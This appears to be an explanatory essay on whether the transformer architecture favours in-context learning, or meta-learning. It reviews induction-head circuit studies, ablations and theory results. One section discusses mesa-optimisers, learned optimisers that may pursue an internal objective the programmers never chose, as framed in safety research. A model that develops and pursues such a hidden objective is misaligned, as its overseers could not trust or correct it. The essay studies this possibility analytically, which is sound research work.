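# Do Transformers Tend to Become Meta-Learners? The Evidence from Small and Large Models

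## What it means to say that transformers tend towards meta-learning

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. Developers train one on a great deal of text, then stop changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it. The model's predictions still improve as it reads further into a text, and a few worked examples in the prompt are often enough for it to do a task it wasn't given during training. Researchers call this in-context learning. Some also call it meta-learning, or learning to learn, because they see training as a learning process that has produced another one inside the network.

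Some people go beyond this observation and claim that the transformer architecture itself favours meta-learning, in addition to any effect of the training text and training objective. This would interest people who worry about advanced AI, because a network that has learned to learn may also have acquired an internal optimisation process whose objective no programmer chose. People have used the claim to mean several different things, and its plausibility depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

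### From text to prediction

Before a language model sees any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The cuts can look arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does. Training is then one exercise, over and over. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and gradient descent nudges the weights so that the average loss falls. (Researchers usually give the loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

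A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, then passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues treat the running vector as a shared channel and call it the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

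A standard layer has two parts. The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each position in the text separately. The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. A head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and, for each position $j \le i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The softmax function turns the dot products $q_i \cdot k_j$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at $i$, so the weights determine how much it takes from each position.

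The $W$ matrices stay the same after training, but the attention weights $A_{ij}$ differ for every text. Attention is the only way one token can affect the prediction at another, so anything a transformer picks up from its context must pass through these heads. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly on attention-only transformers, which leave out the feed-forward parts, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding those parts. They reasonably call this "a very dramatic simplification", because the feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

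### Two measures of in-context learning

"In-context learning" has two technical senses, and they don't always give the same answer.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, judged meta-learning by performance on a task. Without changing GPT-3's weights, they gave it a prompt containing demonstrations, typically between 10 and 100, followed by an unfinished example to complete. On TriviaQA, a trivia question benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On most of their tasks, demonstrations tended to help larger models more, which they said perhaps suggests that larger models are better meta-learners.

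The other sense is that a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, with no particular task involved. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss at each position in the text and found that it falls, on average, as the amount of preceding text grows. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, summarized this as a single score, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. A larger score means more in-context learning. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but found that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

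This score hardly depends on model size. After an early stretch of training, the drop in loss is roughly 0.4 nats for any model with two or more layers, from a tiny two-layer network to one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this strange. Part of the explanation is that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens, well before the range the score covers, and then improve by about the same amount from a better starting point. Bigger transformers therefore look like better in-context learners on the few-shot measure but not on the loss measure, even though the underlying models may well be the same.

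The loss measure has another limitation, which matters more for a claim about architecture. A falling curve shows that a model uses its context, but not, on its own, that the model's design made it do so. Text gets easier to predict as one sees more of it. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), this is a mathematical fact about the data: the entropy of the next token given the preceding $n$ tokens cannot rise as $n$ grows. A perfect predictor of any design would therefore show falling loss. The pattern also varies with the kind of data. According to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), loss follows a power law plus a constant for position in language and for frames in video, but for images it is highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether the trend they saw in text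 came from language or from the architecture and its training.

### Learning to learn, and the quarrel over the word

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, give a definition of meta-learning that is precise enough to work with. Take any function that receives a set of labelled examples $D$ and a new input $x'$, and returns a prediction $y'$. That function counts as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as $D$ gets larger. Meta-learning is the search for such functions. When the function is a neural network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the search minimises

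$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{j} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1}, x_j),\, y_j\big)\right],$$

that is, the loss $\ell$ on each example given the examples before it, summed over the sequence and averaged over many different tasks.

Ordinary language modelling has almost the same form as explicit meta-training. It also minimises a sum of losses in which each prediction may draw on everything earlier in the sequence. Nobody deliberately supplies tasks, but Brown and colleagues point out that a single stretch of text sometimes repeats a small task several times, so text may supply some tasks anyway. The objective and the data are therefore plausible causes of meta-learning, apart from any effect of attention.

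People usually describe the arrangement as two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which slowly changes the weights. The inner loop is whatever learning happens while the trained network reads its input, with the weights fixed. Brown and colleagues call the inner loop "in-context learning". The alternative is in-weights learning, where training stores the answer in the weights so that the model can give it without help from the context. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the inner algorithm may have a different learning rate or updating procedure from the outer one, or biases that the outer one lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the labels, with the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples in the prompt guiding the outer one.

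The definition of meta-learning doesn't require a transformer. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used LSTMs for meta-learning. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward as it goes. Kirsch and colleagues cite that work, along with recurrent systems from 2016, as forerunners of their own. So transformers aren't the only networks that can learn to learn, and any special tendency they have towards it must be a matter of degree.

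Whether in-context learning deserves the name "meta-learning" at all is a separate quarrel. Olsson and colleagues avoid the word. In their view it implies that the model is learning how to do something new, when it might only be "locating" an ability it already has, and they call the implication "controversial and not entirely precise in its meaning". Brown and colleagues use the word freely, but with a footnote: they intend it to cover both possibilities, and only to describe the two-loop structure. (The two papers share several authors, Tom Brown among them, so this is hardly a clash of schools.)

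In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify which of its existing abilities to apply. In task learning, it uses them to work out a mapping that it did not have before. An example in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2025) happens to show how hard the two are to tell apart. After "happy" paired with "positive" and "sad" with "negative", a model can complete "blue" with "negative". After "green" paired with "cool" and "yellow" with "warm", it can complete the same word with "cool". The context changes the answer, but a model trained on the web has already seen "blue" used many times for both the mood and the colour, so it may have used the two examples only to recognise which sense was meant.

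Testing for task learning requires mappings that the model can't have learned in training. Kirsch and colleagues created such mappings by scrambling images with random projections and shuffling the labels, then compared accuracy at the start and end of a sequence of examples. If a model improves along the sequence only on tasks from its training set, they call this task identification, which is close to recognition. If it also improves on tasks unlike any it trained on, they call this general learning-to-learn. In task memorisation, the model does well on familiar tasks from the first example and gains nothing from the rest.

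The two kinds of behaviour are not sharply distinct, since a model might assemble a "new" mapping from familiar pieces. *From Frege to chatGPT* observes that a problem can be new to the inner loop but entirely familiar to the outer loop. Both kinds of behaviour raise few-shot accuracy and lower the loss at late positions, so neither standard measure can separate them.

### What counts as a learned optimiser

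Safety researchers' interest in meta-learning comes from a narrower idea, the learned optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies, since it searches through settings of the weights for ones with low loss. When it produces a network that also qualifies, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". The learned optimiser's objective is whichever one training produced, and it may not match the loss that the programmers specified.

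Whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search itself; a person did the searching when designing it.

In-context learning in general requires much less than this. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This copying greatly improves a model's predictions on repetitive text, but the head doesn't compare candidates against an explicit objective, so it isn't an optimiser on Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Olsson and colleagues, who argue that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning in small models, report that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". Conversely,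 a network that chose its moves by tree search would be an optimiser even if it never got better at anything while running.

A single network may also use several mechanisms for in-context learning at once. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the predictions of one two-layer transformer come from four separate circuits, one of which is an induction head. Each circuit emulates a different statistical predictor.

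*From Frege to chatGPT* merges these ideas by using "mesa-optimization" for the inner loop, whatever runs there. That usage makes nearly every in-context learner a learned optimiser and removes most of the content from the safety question. Hubinger and colleagues did think that meta-learning research on recurrent networks came closer than any other existing work to producing mesa-optimisers. But in one of their main examples, as they present it, they infer that the network must be running a learning procedure inside because it copes with very varied environments without retraining. Under their own definition, such behaviour can't settle whether the network is a mesa-optimiser.

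### How the claim grew

Elhage and colleagues published their circuit analysis of small attention-only transformers on 22 December 2021. They found induction heads in two-layer models but never in one-layer models, and these heads could explain in-context learning in the two-layer models. They expected the finding to partly apply to larger models, which they left for a second paper.

Commentary on an AI safety forum that same month went further, describing induction heads as a basic mechanism that all transformer language models seem to use and that drives their ability to "meta-learn". Here "meta-learn" meant becoming more accurate over a longer context, which is the loss-by-position sense. The same commentary described it as puzzling that large models did no better than small ones by that standard, and raised the possibility that all of this was task recognition.

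In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as only correlational for the claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That December, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the description from copying to optimisation, calling language models "meta-optimizers" that in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in the prompt.

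Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues made the boldest version of the claim in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, which first circulated in September 2023 and became a workshop paper in 2024. They hypothesise that transformers perform well because of an "architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". They define mesa-optimisation as a process that constructs an internal learning objective and then solves it by optimisation, all within a single pass through the network. This is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than the loose usage is, but the resemblance can mislead. An objective like "fit a line to the points seen so far" would satisfy the wording, while Hubinger and colleagues worried most about objectives that generalise to the real world. The evidence in the workshop paper comes from transformers trained on simple sequence tasks, and the abstract uses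 only "might" in its claim about large language models.

Meta-learning researchers described the same architecture in nearly opposite terms. Kirsch and colleagues chose transformers because they are black boxes with few inductive biases (built-in leanings towards one kind of solution), and Wu and colleagues treat in-context learning as meta-learning "with minimal inductive bias". The contradiction is partly resolved by what they are comparing transformers with. Other meta-learning systems have gradient descent or a distance measure built in by hand, and a transformer assumes very little next to those. It could still lean further towards in-context learning than a recurrent network does. But if the transformer's advantage is that it assumes so little, then its in-context learning must come mostly from the breadth of its training data, which isn't what "architectural bias" suggests.

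### Four readings of the claim

"Transformers tend to become meta-learners" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. It is easy to give evidence for one meaning and then write as if it established another.

On the *capacity* reading, transformers can represent in-context learning, meaning that some setting of the weights makes a transformer act as a learning algorithm. Mathematical constructions already establish this. Wu and colleagues prove that, for classification tasks and under mild assumptions, a transformer of finite depth can exactly reproduce the predictions of several standard hand-designed meta-learners, including ones that run gradient descent on the examples and ones that compare a new input with each example in turn. This reading is the easiest to defend but the least informative, because training may not find suitable weights even if they exist, and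 other architectures may well have them too.

The *default* reading is that transformers acquire in-context learning under ordinary training, without anyone arranging for it. Supporting this claim requires training many models that vary in size, text and random starting point, and checking whether they learn in context. Olsson and colleagues provide evidence of this type by following 34 models through training, but they trained each model only once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Even if every transformer trained on web text learned in context, the web text might be responsible.

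On the *preference* reading, a transformer that could reach low training loss either by memorising the answers or by learning from the context tends to end up learning from the context. Ordinary text is a poor test of this because it rewards both strategies. Experimenters need a training set that is small enough to memorise and on which the two strategies do equally well, and then a test on which they give different answers. They also have to keep testing throughout training, since the strategy a network picks up first may not be the one it ends with. The preference cannot be unconditional, because Kirsch and colleagues' transformers memorised when the number of training tasks was small.

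On the *comparative* reading, transformers tend towards meta-learning more than other architectures do. Testing this requires training the architectures on the same data, with similar model sizes and similar effort spent on tuning. The obvious alternatives are recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier token. The comparison also needs a stated measure, because one architecture might need fewer training tasks before it starts to learn in context, while another reaches higher accuracy once it does.

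Strictly speaking, only experiments that vary the architecture while holding the data and objective fixed can show an *architectural* tendency. The comparative reading requires such experiments. The default and preference readings could be true of transformers and equally true of all other sequence predictors, in which case the tendency would not be specific to the transformer architecture.

None of the four is about optimisers. A transformer could have the capacity for in-context learning, acquire it by default, tend to use it instead of memorising and outperform every rival at it, using only lookup and copying. The hypothesis of von Oswald and colleagues therefore also needs evidence from inside the network about which algorithm is running, which accuracy figures can't provide.

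## Circuit studies of small attention-only transformers

Elhage and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in the smallest transformers that could provide it. They trained attention-only models with zero, one and two layers, most with 12 heads per layer, and tried to work out from the weights what each head computes. Leaving out the feed-forward layers makes this feasible. With the attention weights $A_{ij}$ fixed at their values for a given text, the rest of the model is matrix multiplication (apart from a rescaling step), and its output is a sum of contributions from separate paths between the input tokens and the prediction.

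### One layer: lookup tables and crude copying

Let $t_j$ stand for the token at position $j$, written as a vector with a single 1 in it. The matrix $W_E$ turns that vector into the initial residual stream, and $W_U$ turns the final stream into scores for the next token. A one-layer attention-only model then computes

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E\big)\,t_j ,$$

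where $h$ runs over the heads.

The first term depends only on the current token, so at best it can store how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Any information from the rest of the text has to come through the second term, where each head amounts to two tables. The first, the matrix in brackets, lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The second, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

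Large entries in the two tables combine into rules about three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. If "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one such rule raises the score of "nes", on the way to "Knesset". Because the rules are split over two tables, they come with mistakes built in. A head that helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", since neither table has an entry for all three tokens together. Errors of this type were common in the trained models. (The rules aren't fully independent either. The softmax makes earlier tokens compete for a head's attention, so the effect of one rule depends on what else is in the text.)

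Most of the rules involve copying. A head mostly attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and attending to a token usually makes that token more probable as the next one. A name that has appeared once in a text therefore becomes more likely to be predicted later, in places where a name would fit.

The researchers counted the copying heads by computing the eigenvalues of each head's output table, which spared them from reading billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the score of that same mixture, and a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it ought to copy. But the result agreed with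 what they saw when they inspected the tables by hand.

They describe this copying as a very primitive form of in-context learning, which seems fair because the text provides little more than a list of tokens that have occurred, while the weights encode which tokens can follow which.

### Two layers: the induction head

Second-layer heads can do more than store additional skip-trigrams because they read a residual stream to which the first-layer heads have already written. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The output of a first-layer head can enter a second-layer head through its query, its key or its value. Composition through the value moves information in two hops. Composition through the query or key changes where the second head attends, which allows attention patterns that no first-layer head can produce.

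In the two-layer model they studied, the most important composition ran through the keys. Several second-layer heads, the induction heads, built their keys from the output of a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. They tested composition through the values by running the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen, and found that it had only a small effect on the loss.

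Suppose the text so far is C A B D A, with each letter a token. A appeared once before and was followed by B, so in repetitive text B is a good guess for the next token. The circuit predicts B as follows.

In the first layer, the previous-token head at each position attends one step back and copies that token's identity into a part of the residual stream that the current token's embedding doesn't occupy. The third position now encodes both its own token, B, and the token before it, A.

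In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys mostly from the copied information in the residual stream rather than from each token's own identity, so the key at each position in effect encodes the previous token. The query comes from the current token, here the final A, and the head's weights make the dot product large when the query and key encode the same token.

| Position | Token | Token encoded in the key | Match with the query A |
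|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | none | no |
| 2 | A | C | no |
| 3 | B | A | yes |
| 4 | D | B | no |
| 5 | A | D | no |

The only match is at position 3. If, for illustration, a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives position 3 a weight of $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or about 0.99. The head's value comes from the token at position 3 itself, which is B, and its output table is a copying table, so the head raises the score of B.

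If the next token is B, the same steps at position 6 match the key at position 4 and raise the score of D. The head can therefore continue a repeated passage until the repetition ends. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

It helps to put the two kinds of head next to each other in symbols. Write $e(t)$ for the embedding of a token and $M$ for a matrix that training has fixed. Leaving position aside, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

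$$e(t_i)^\top M\, e(t_j) \quad\text{in a first-layer head, and}\quad e(t_i)^\top M\, e(t_{j-1}) \quad\text{in an induction head.}$$

The difference is a single subscript, but a first-layer head can't make up for it. If the first two letters of the example are swapped, the text reads A C B D A, and C becomes the right guess. A first-layer head's score for B depends only on the final A, the B and the distance between them. The swap changes none of these, so the score stays the same even though a different token now precedes B. An earlier head has to supply the information about the preceding token, and a one-layer model has no earlier head.

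One-layer models can imitate induction in the special case of words like "Ralph", which are one token after a space but two tokens without it. Elhage and colleagues found first-layer heads that attend from "R" back to the whole word and raise the score of "alph". This works because the earlier token contains both halves, so a fixed table entry linking it to "alph" is enough.

Theorists have since made the argument about one and two layers precise, and trained models show the same difference. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from first-order Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Unlike single-layer models, models with two or more layers consistently developed an induction mechanism.

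### Does the circuit really work this way?

Researchers who infer an algorithm from a model's weights may see what they hope to see. Elhage and colleagues tested their account on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. No training text looks like this, and knowing which tokens tend to follow which doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places in the repeated copies, so they can't be looking up familiar phrases in a table.

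This is also the best reason for calling the circuit a learner, though a simple one. Kirsch and colleagues' definition requires predictions that improve with more examples. Here the examples are pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a longer text supplies more of them. Olsson and colleagues compare induction heads to the nearest-neighbour method, which handles a new case by finding the most similar stored case and reusing its answer. Induction heads apply a method fixed during training to cases they find in the text.

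The second check returned to the weights. If the account is right, an induction head's matching and copying matrices should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads in the model scored near the maximum on both. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their unusually large key composition. They replied that a large interaction needn't be positive, which is right, since the size of a matrix doesn't constrain the signs of its eigenvalues.

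The original figure in their paper mistakenly showed composition with only one first-layer head, because a software bug had hidden some of the composition. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head has the same role, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit in the table above is therefore the minimal version, and real models often have more elaborate ones.

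A replication by Adam Scherlis's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much the minimal version leaves out. Scherlis described the work in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The team reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with one previous-token head and one induction head. They replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained, compared with removing the head.

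For the previous-token head, the rule "attend exactly one token back" recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Letting the head also match on two tokens (after A B C, a second A B leads to C) recovered a further 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore depends on attention that these rules don't describe.

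Redwood later applied a stricter method to a similar model. Its write-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, starts from a simple hypothesis much like the one above and validates claims about which parts of the model matter, but it doesn't reach hypotheses that are fully specific or fully understandable to a person. Even in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, researchers know the algorithm only to a good approximation.

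### The phase change in models of one to six layers

Elhage and colleagues studied models that were already trained. Olsson and colleagues followed models through training to find out when the circuit appears and how much in-context learning depends on it. Their small models had one to six layers, with and without feed-forward parts. They trained each model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of it. The training text was filtered web pages, books and several smaller sources, and about 10% of it was Python code.

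Weights are much harder to interpret in models with feed-forward layers, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behaviour. It tests each head on a repeated sequence of random tokens, measuring whether the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and whether it raises the attended token's score. In small attention-only models, these measures correlated well with ones taken from the weights.

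In every small model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. The in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a short window early in training, then stayed there. After the window, the loss kept falling beyond about the 50th token of a text, where it had largely leveled off before. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there, the only part of training in which it wasn't convex. The one-layer models showed none of this. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change and date it to between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their main text, but to between 1 and 3 billion in their notes on the small models.

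"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also looks at which predictions changed, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes involved repetition. The models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which takes several tokens, once it had already appeared in the text. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both of these changes.

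Still, the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Changes to the training schedule are another possible cause. Olsson and colleagues say that none of these changes coincides with the window, but the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier of the two dates they give. The one-layer models, however, had the same schedule and data and showed no bump, so neither the schedule nor the data can be the whole explanation.

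They themselves raise a more serious possibility, that the models learned at this point to compose heads in general. Induction heads would then be one result of this ability, alongside other mechanisms that account for some of the in-context learning.

### Changing the keys and removing the heads

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. If one-layer models fail only because a key can't contain information about the preceding token, then supplying that information directly should repair them. Their "smeared key" models replace each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

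$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h .$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is one trainable number per head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is near 0, the key at B's position in the example is nearly A's key, so the final A can match it without an earlier layer. The change adds 12 numbers to a one-layer model with 12 heads.

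One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change and acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained the same way. This timing is informative because two-layer models could already build induction heads, and smeared keys only made that easier.

This partly answers the worry about composition in general. The jump in in-context learning can't require composition between layers, because it also occurs in a model with only one layer. It does require, at least, that the model can match the current token against the one before each candidate. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, and leave open what else larger models might use.

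Their strongest evidence comes from ablation. They removed heads from the small models one at a time, at snapshots throughout training, and recomputed the losses on 10,000 passages of text. In the version they mainly report, a removed head no longer contributes to the output, directly or through the values of later heads, but later heads keep the attention patterns that it helped to produce. Because a previous-token head acts by shaping the attention of induction heads, removing it this way leaves most of its effect in place, and the method attributes in-context learning to the heads that do the copying.

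Removing the induction heads from the attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning at every stage from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, because without feed-forward layers the prediction is close to a plain sum of contributions from the heads and the current token, and the current token's contribution can't depend on the context. One-layer models have many copying heads but never go through the phase change, which also rules out crude copying, the main alternative explanation, for two-layer models.

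Removing most of the other heads raised the score, making in-context learning appear to increase. This happens because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. When its general knowledge is damaged, the context has more left to contribute, so the gap between early and late tokens widens. A higher score can therefore mean a worse model, which matters when researchers use the score to compare models.

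Results for the small models with feed-forward layers were similar but messier. Removing a head can disturb later feed-forward layers in ways that have little to do with the head's normal function, so Olsson and colleagues treat these ablations as only suggestive about whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. They also list several results they couldn't explain. In the six-layer model with feed-forward layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that wasn't an induction head appeared late in training, and removing it had an effect much like undoing the phase change.

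### From a circuit to a tendency

Of the four readings of the claim, the capacity reading gets the most secure support from this work. The weights of trained models contain a procedure that works on arbitrary tokens and that researchers can follow step by step. The work also supports the default reading, within limits. Every transformer in these experiments with at least two layers learned to use its context in this way, on ordinary text and without special encouragement. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, but they saw the same phase change in a second set of small models trained only on books, and Redwood's replication makes a fluke less likely.

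The small models that kept their feed-forward layers also went through the phase change, with similar scores before and after. Removing those layers therefore probably didn't cause the result, even though a model without them has less capacity to store answers, which could make it rely more on context.

The preference reading has no such support. In the small models, induction heads appeared only after a billion or more tokens, when the models had already learned simpler statistics, such as which token usually follows which. That order suggests that a transformer first learns whatever is easy to learn and useful, which at the beginning is in-weights learning. The experiments also didn't offer a real choice between memorising and learning from context, because the models never saw the same training data twice and so would have gained very little from memorising particular passages.

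In Elhage and colleagues' original analysis of the two-layer model, most heads did not compose significantly with any other head and behaved roughly like additional skip-trigram tables. The corrected figure makes that count less certain, though the main composition it adds also feeds induction heads. Elhage and colleagues guessed that a few induction heads help the model more than the skip-trigram heads they displace, but that further skip-trigram heads are then a competitive use of the remaining space. On this view, training divides a limited number of heads according to how much each use lowers the loss, rather than favouring learning from context in general.

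Induction lowers the loss more in text that repeats itself. An induction head is useful because a sequence that has occurred once in a document is much more likely than chance to occur again. Names recur in stories, phrases in articles, and variable names constantly in code. In text without this tendency, an induction head would be useless, or harmful as it was for "Mrs Potter".

The form of the repetition matters too. If every repeat in the training text came exactly six tokens after the original, a first-layer head that always attended five positions back would copy the right token, and the two-step circuit would be unnecessary. In a comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported that models easily learn induction on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens. He thought the context length needed depended more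 on the dataset than on the model. None of the small-model experiments removed repetition from the training text to see whether induction heads would still form, and the books-only set was a poor test of this because books also contain repetition.

The models in these two papers keep information about position out of the residual stream. OpenAI's GPT-2 includes it, and Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 performs the same function with a different circuit. One head finds earlier copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and a second head uses those positions to attend to the token after each copy. If two designs learn the same behaviour through different circuits, the most likely reason is that the behaviour helps them predict text. Both designs are still transformers, however, so their shared architecture could also be a cause.

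All 34 models that Olsson and colleagues followed were transformers, as were those that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. A recurrent network trained on the same text might have shown a similar jump, a gradual rise to the same score, or no rise at all, so these studies don't test the comparative reading.

The smeared-key experiment comes closest to showing an effect of architecture. It kept the text and training objective fixed, changed only the model's design, and turned a model that barely learned in context into one that did. But it does not clearly support a tendency of transformers in general, because the model that failed was also a transformer. That model lacked access to the preceding token when computing a key, which either a second attention layer or 12 extra parameters can provide. Mixing each position with its neighbour is a simple convolution that designers can add to almost any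 sequence model. If architecture does favour in-context learning, the cause seems to be the combination of content-based lookup with some way of linking neighbouring tokens, which an ordinary transformer has only from its second layer onwards.

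## Mathematical results on what attention makes easy to learn

Theorists have proved results on several questions about how attention supports in-context learning, and these results don't all lead to the same conclusion. Representation theorems show what a transformer of a given size could compute with ideal weights. Training theorems show which weights gradient descent reaches, in what order and how fast. An older line of theory concerns only which predictions the training objective rewards, regardless of the network's design.

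### What one layer and two layers can represent

In its exact form, the induction task is to output, for each token, whatever followed that token's most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can do this on every input of length $n$ only if

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

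where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. The symbol $\Omega(n)$ means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant while the precision grows only with $\log n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. The gap between one layer and two is therefore exponential.

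The proof turns a transformer into a way of sending messages. Suppose Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a position in that string. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he must name the bit at his position. Alice doesn't know the position, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. Now suppose they write a sequence together, with Alice's bits in every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and a final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The induction answer at the last position is the token after the earlier question mark, which is Alice's third bit.

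In a one-layer transformer, the score a head gives to each token depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore add up her tokens' share of the head's weighted average without knowing what Bob wrote, and send him the totals, which take roughly $mp$ bits per head. Bob adds his share and computes the answer. So $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, where $k$ is about half the sequence length. The argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer can mix each of Alice's bits with the token in front of it, and then she can't compute her share alone.

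Sanford and colleagues allow any functions for the queries, keys, values and final readout, so their bound covers very powerful one-layer models. But it applies only to models that never make a mistake, and it rules out little at ordinary sizes. With 12 heads, a dimension of 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product is about 147,000, so the bound doesn't exclude such a model at a context of a few thousand tokens. In practice, the small one-layer models probably struggled because of the narrower limit from the circuit studies, that a first-layer head's scores ignore each token's neighbour.

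In the other direction, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, give a two-layer construction with a single head in each layer and no feed-forward parts. Their target averages over all earlier matches instead of taking the latest one:

$$\mathrm{IH}(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\sum_{s=2}^{L-1} x_s\;\mathrm{softmax}_s\big(x_L^\top W x_{s-1}\big).$$

The first head uses only position, and the second uses only content. The first head's score falls by a fixed amount $\lambda$ with each step back, so in a long text it puts a share $1-e^{-\lambda}$ of its attention on the previous token, or 99.3% when $\lambda=5$. The error of the whole construction is at most a constant times $e^{-\lambda}$, however long the text is.

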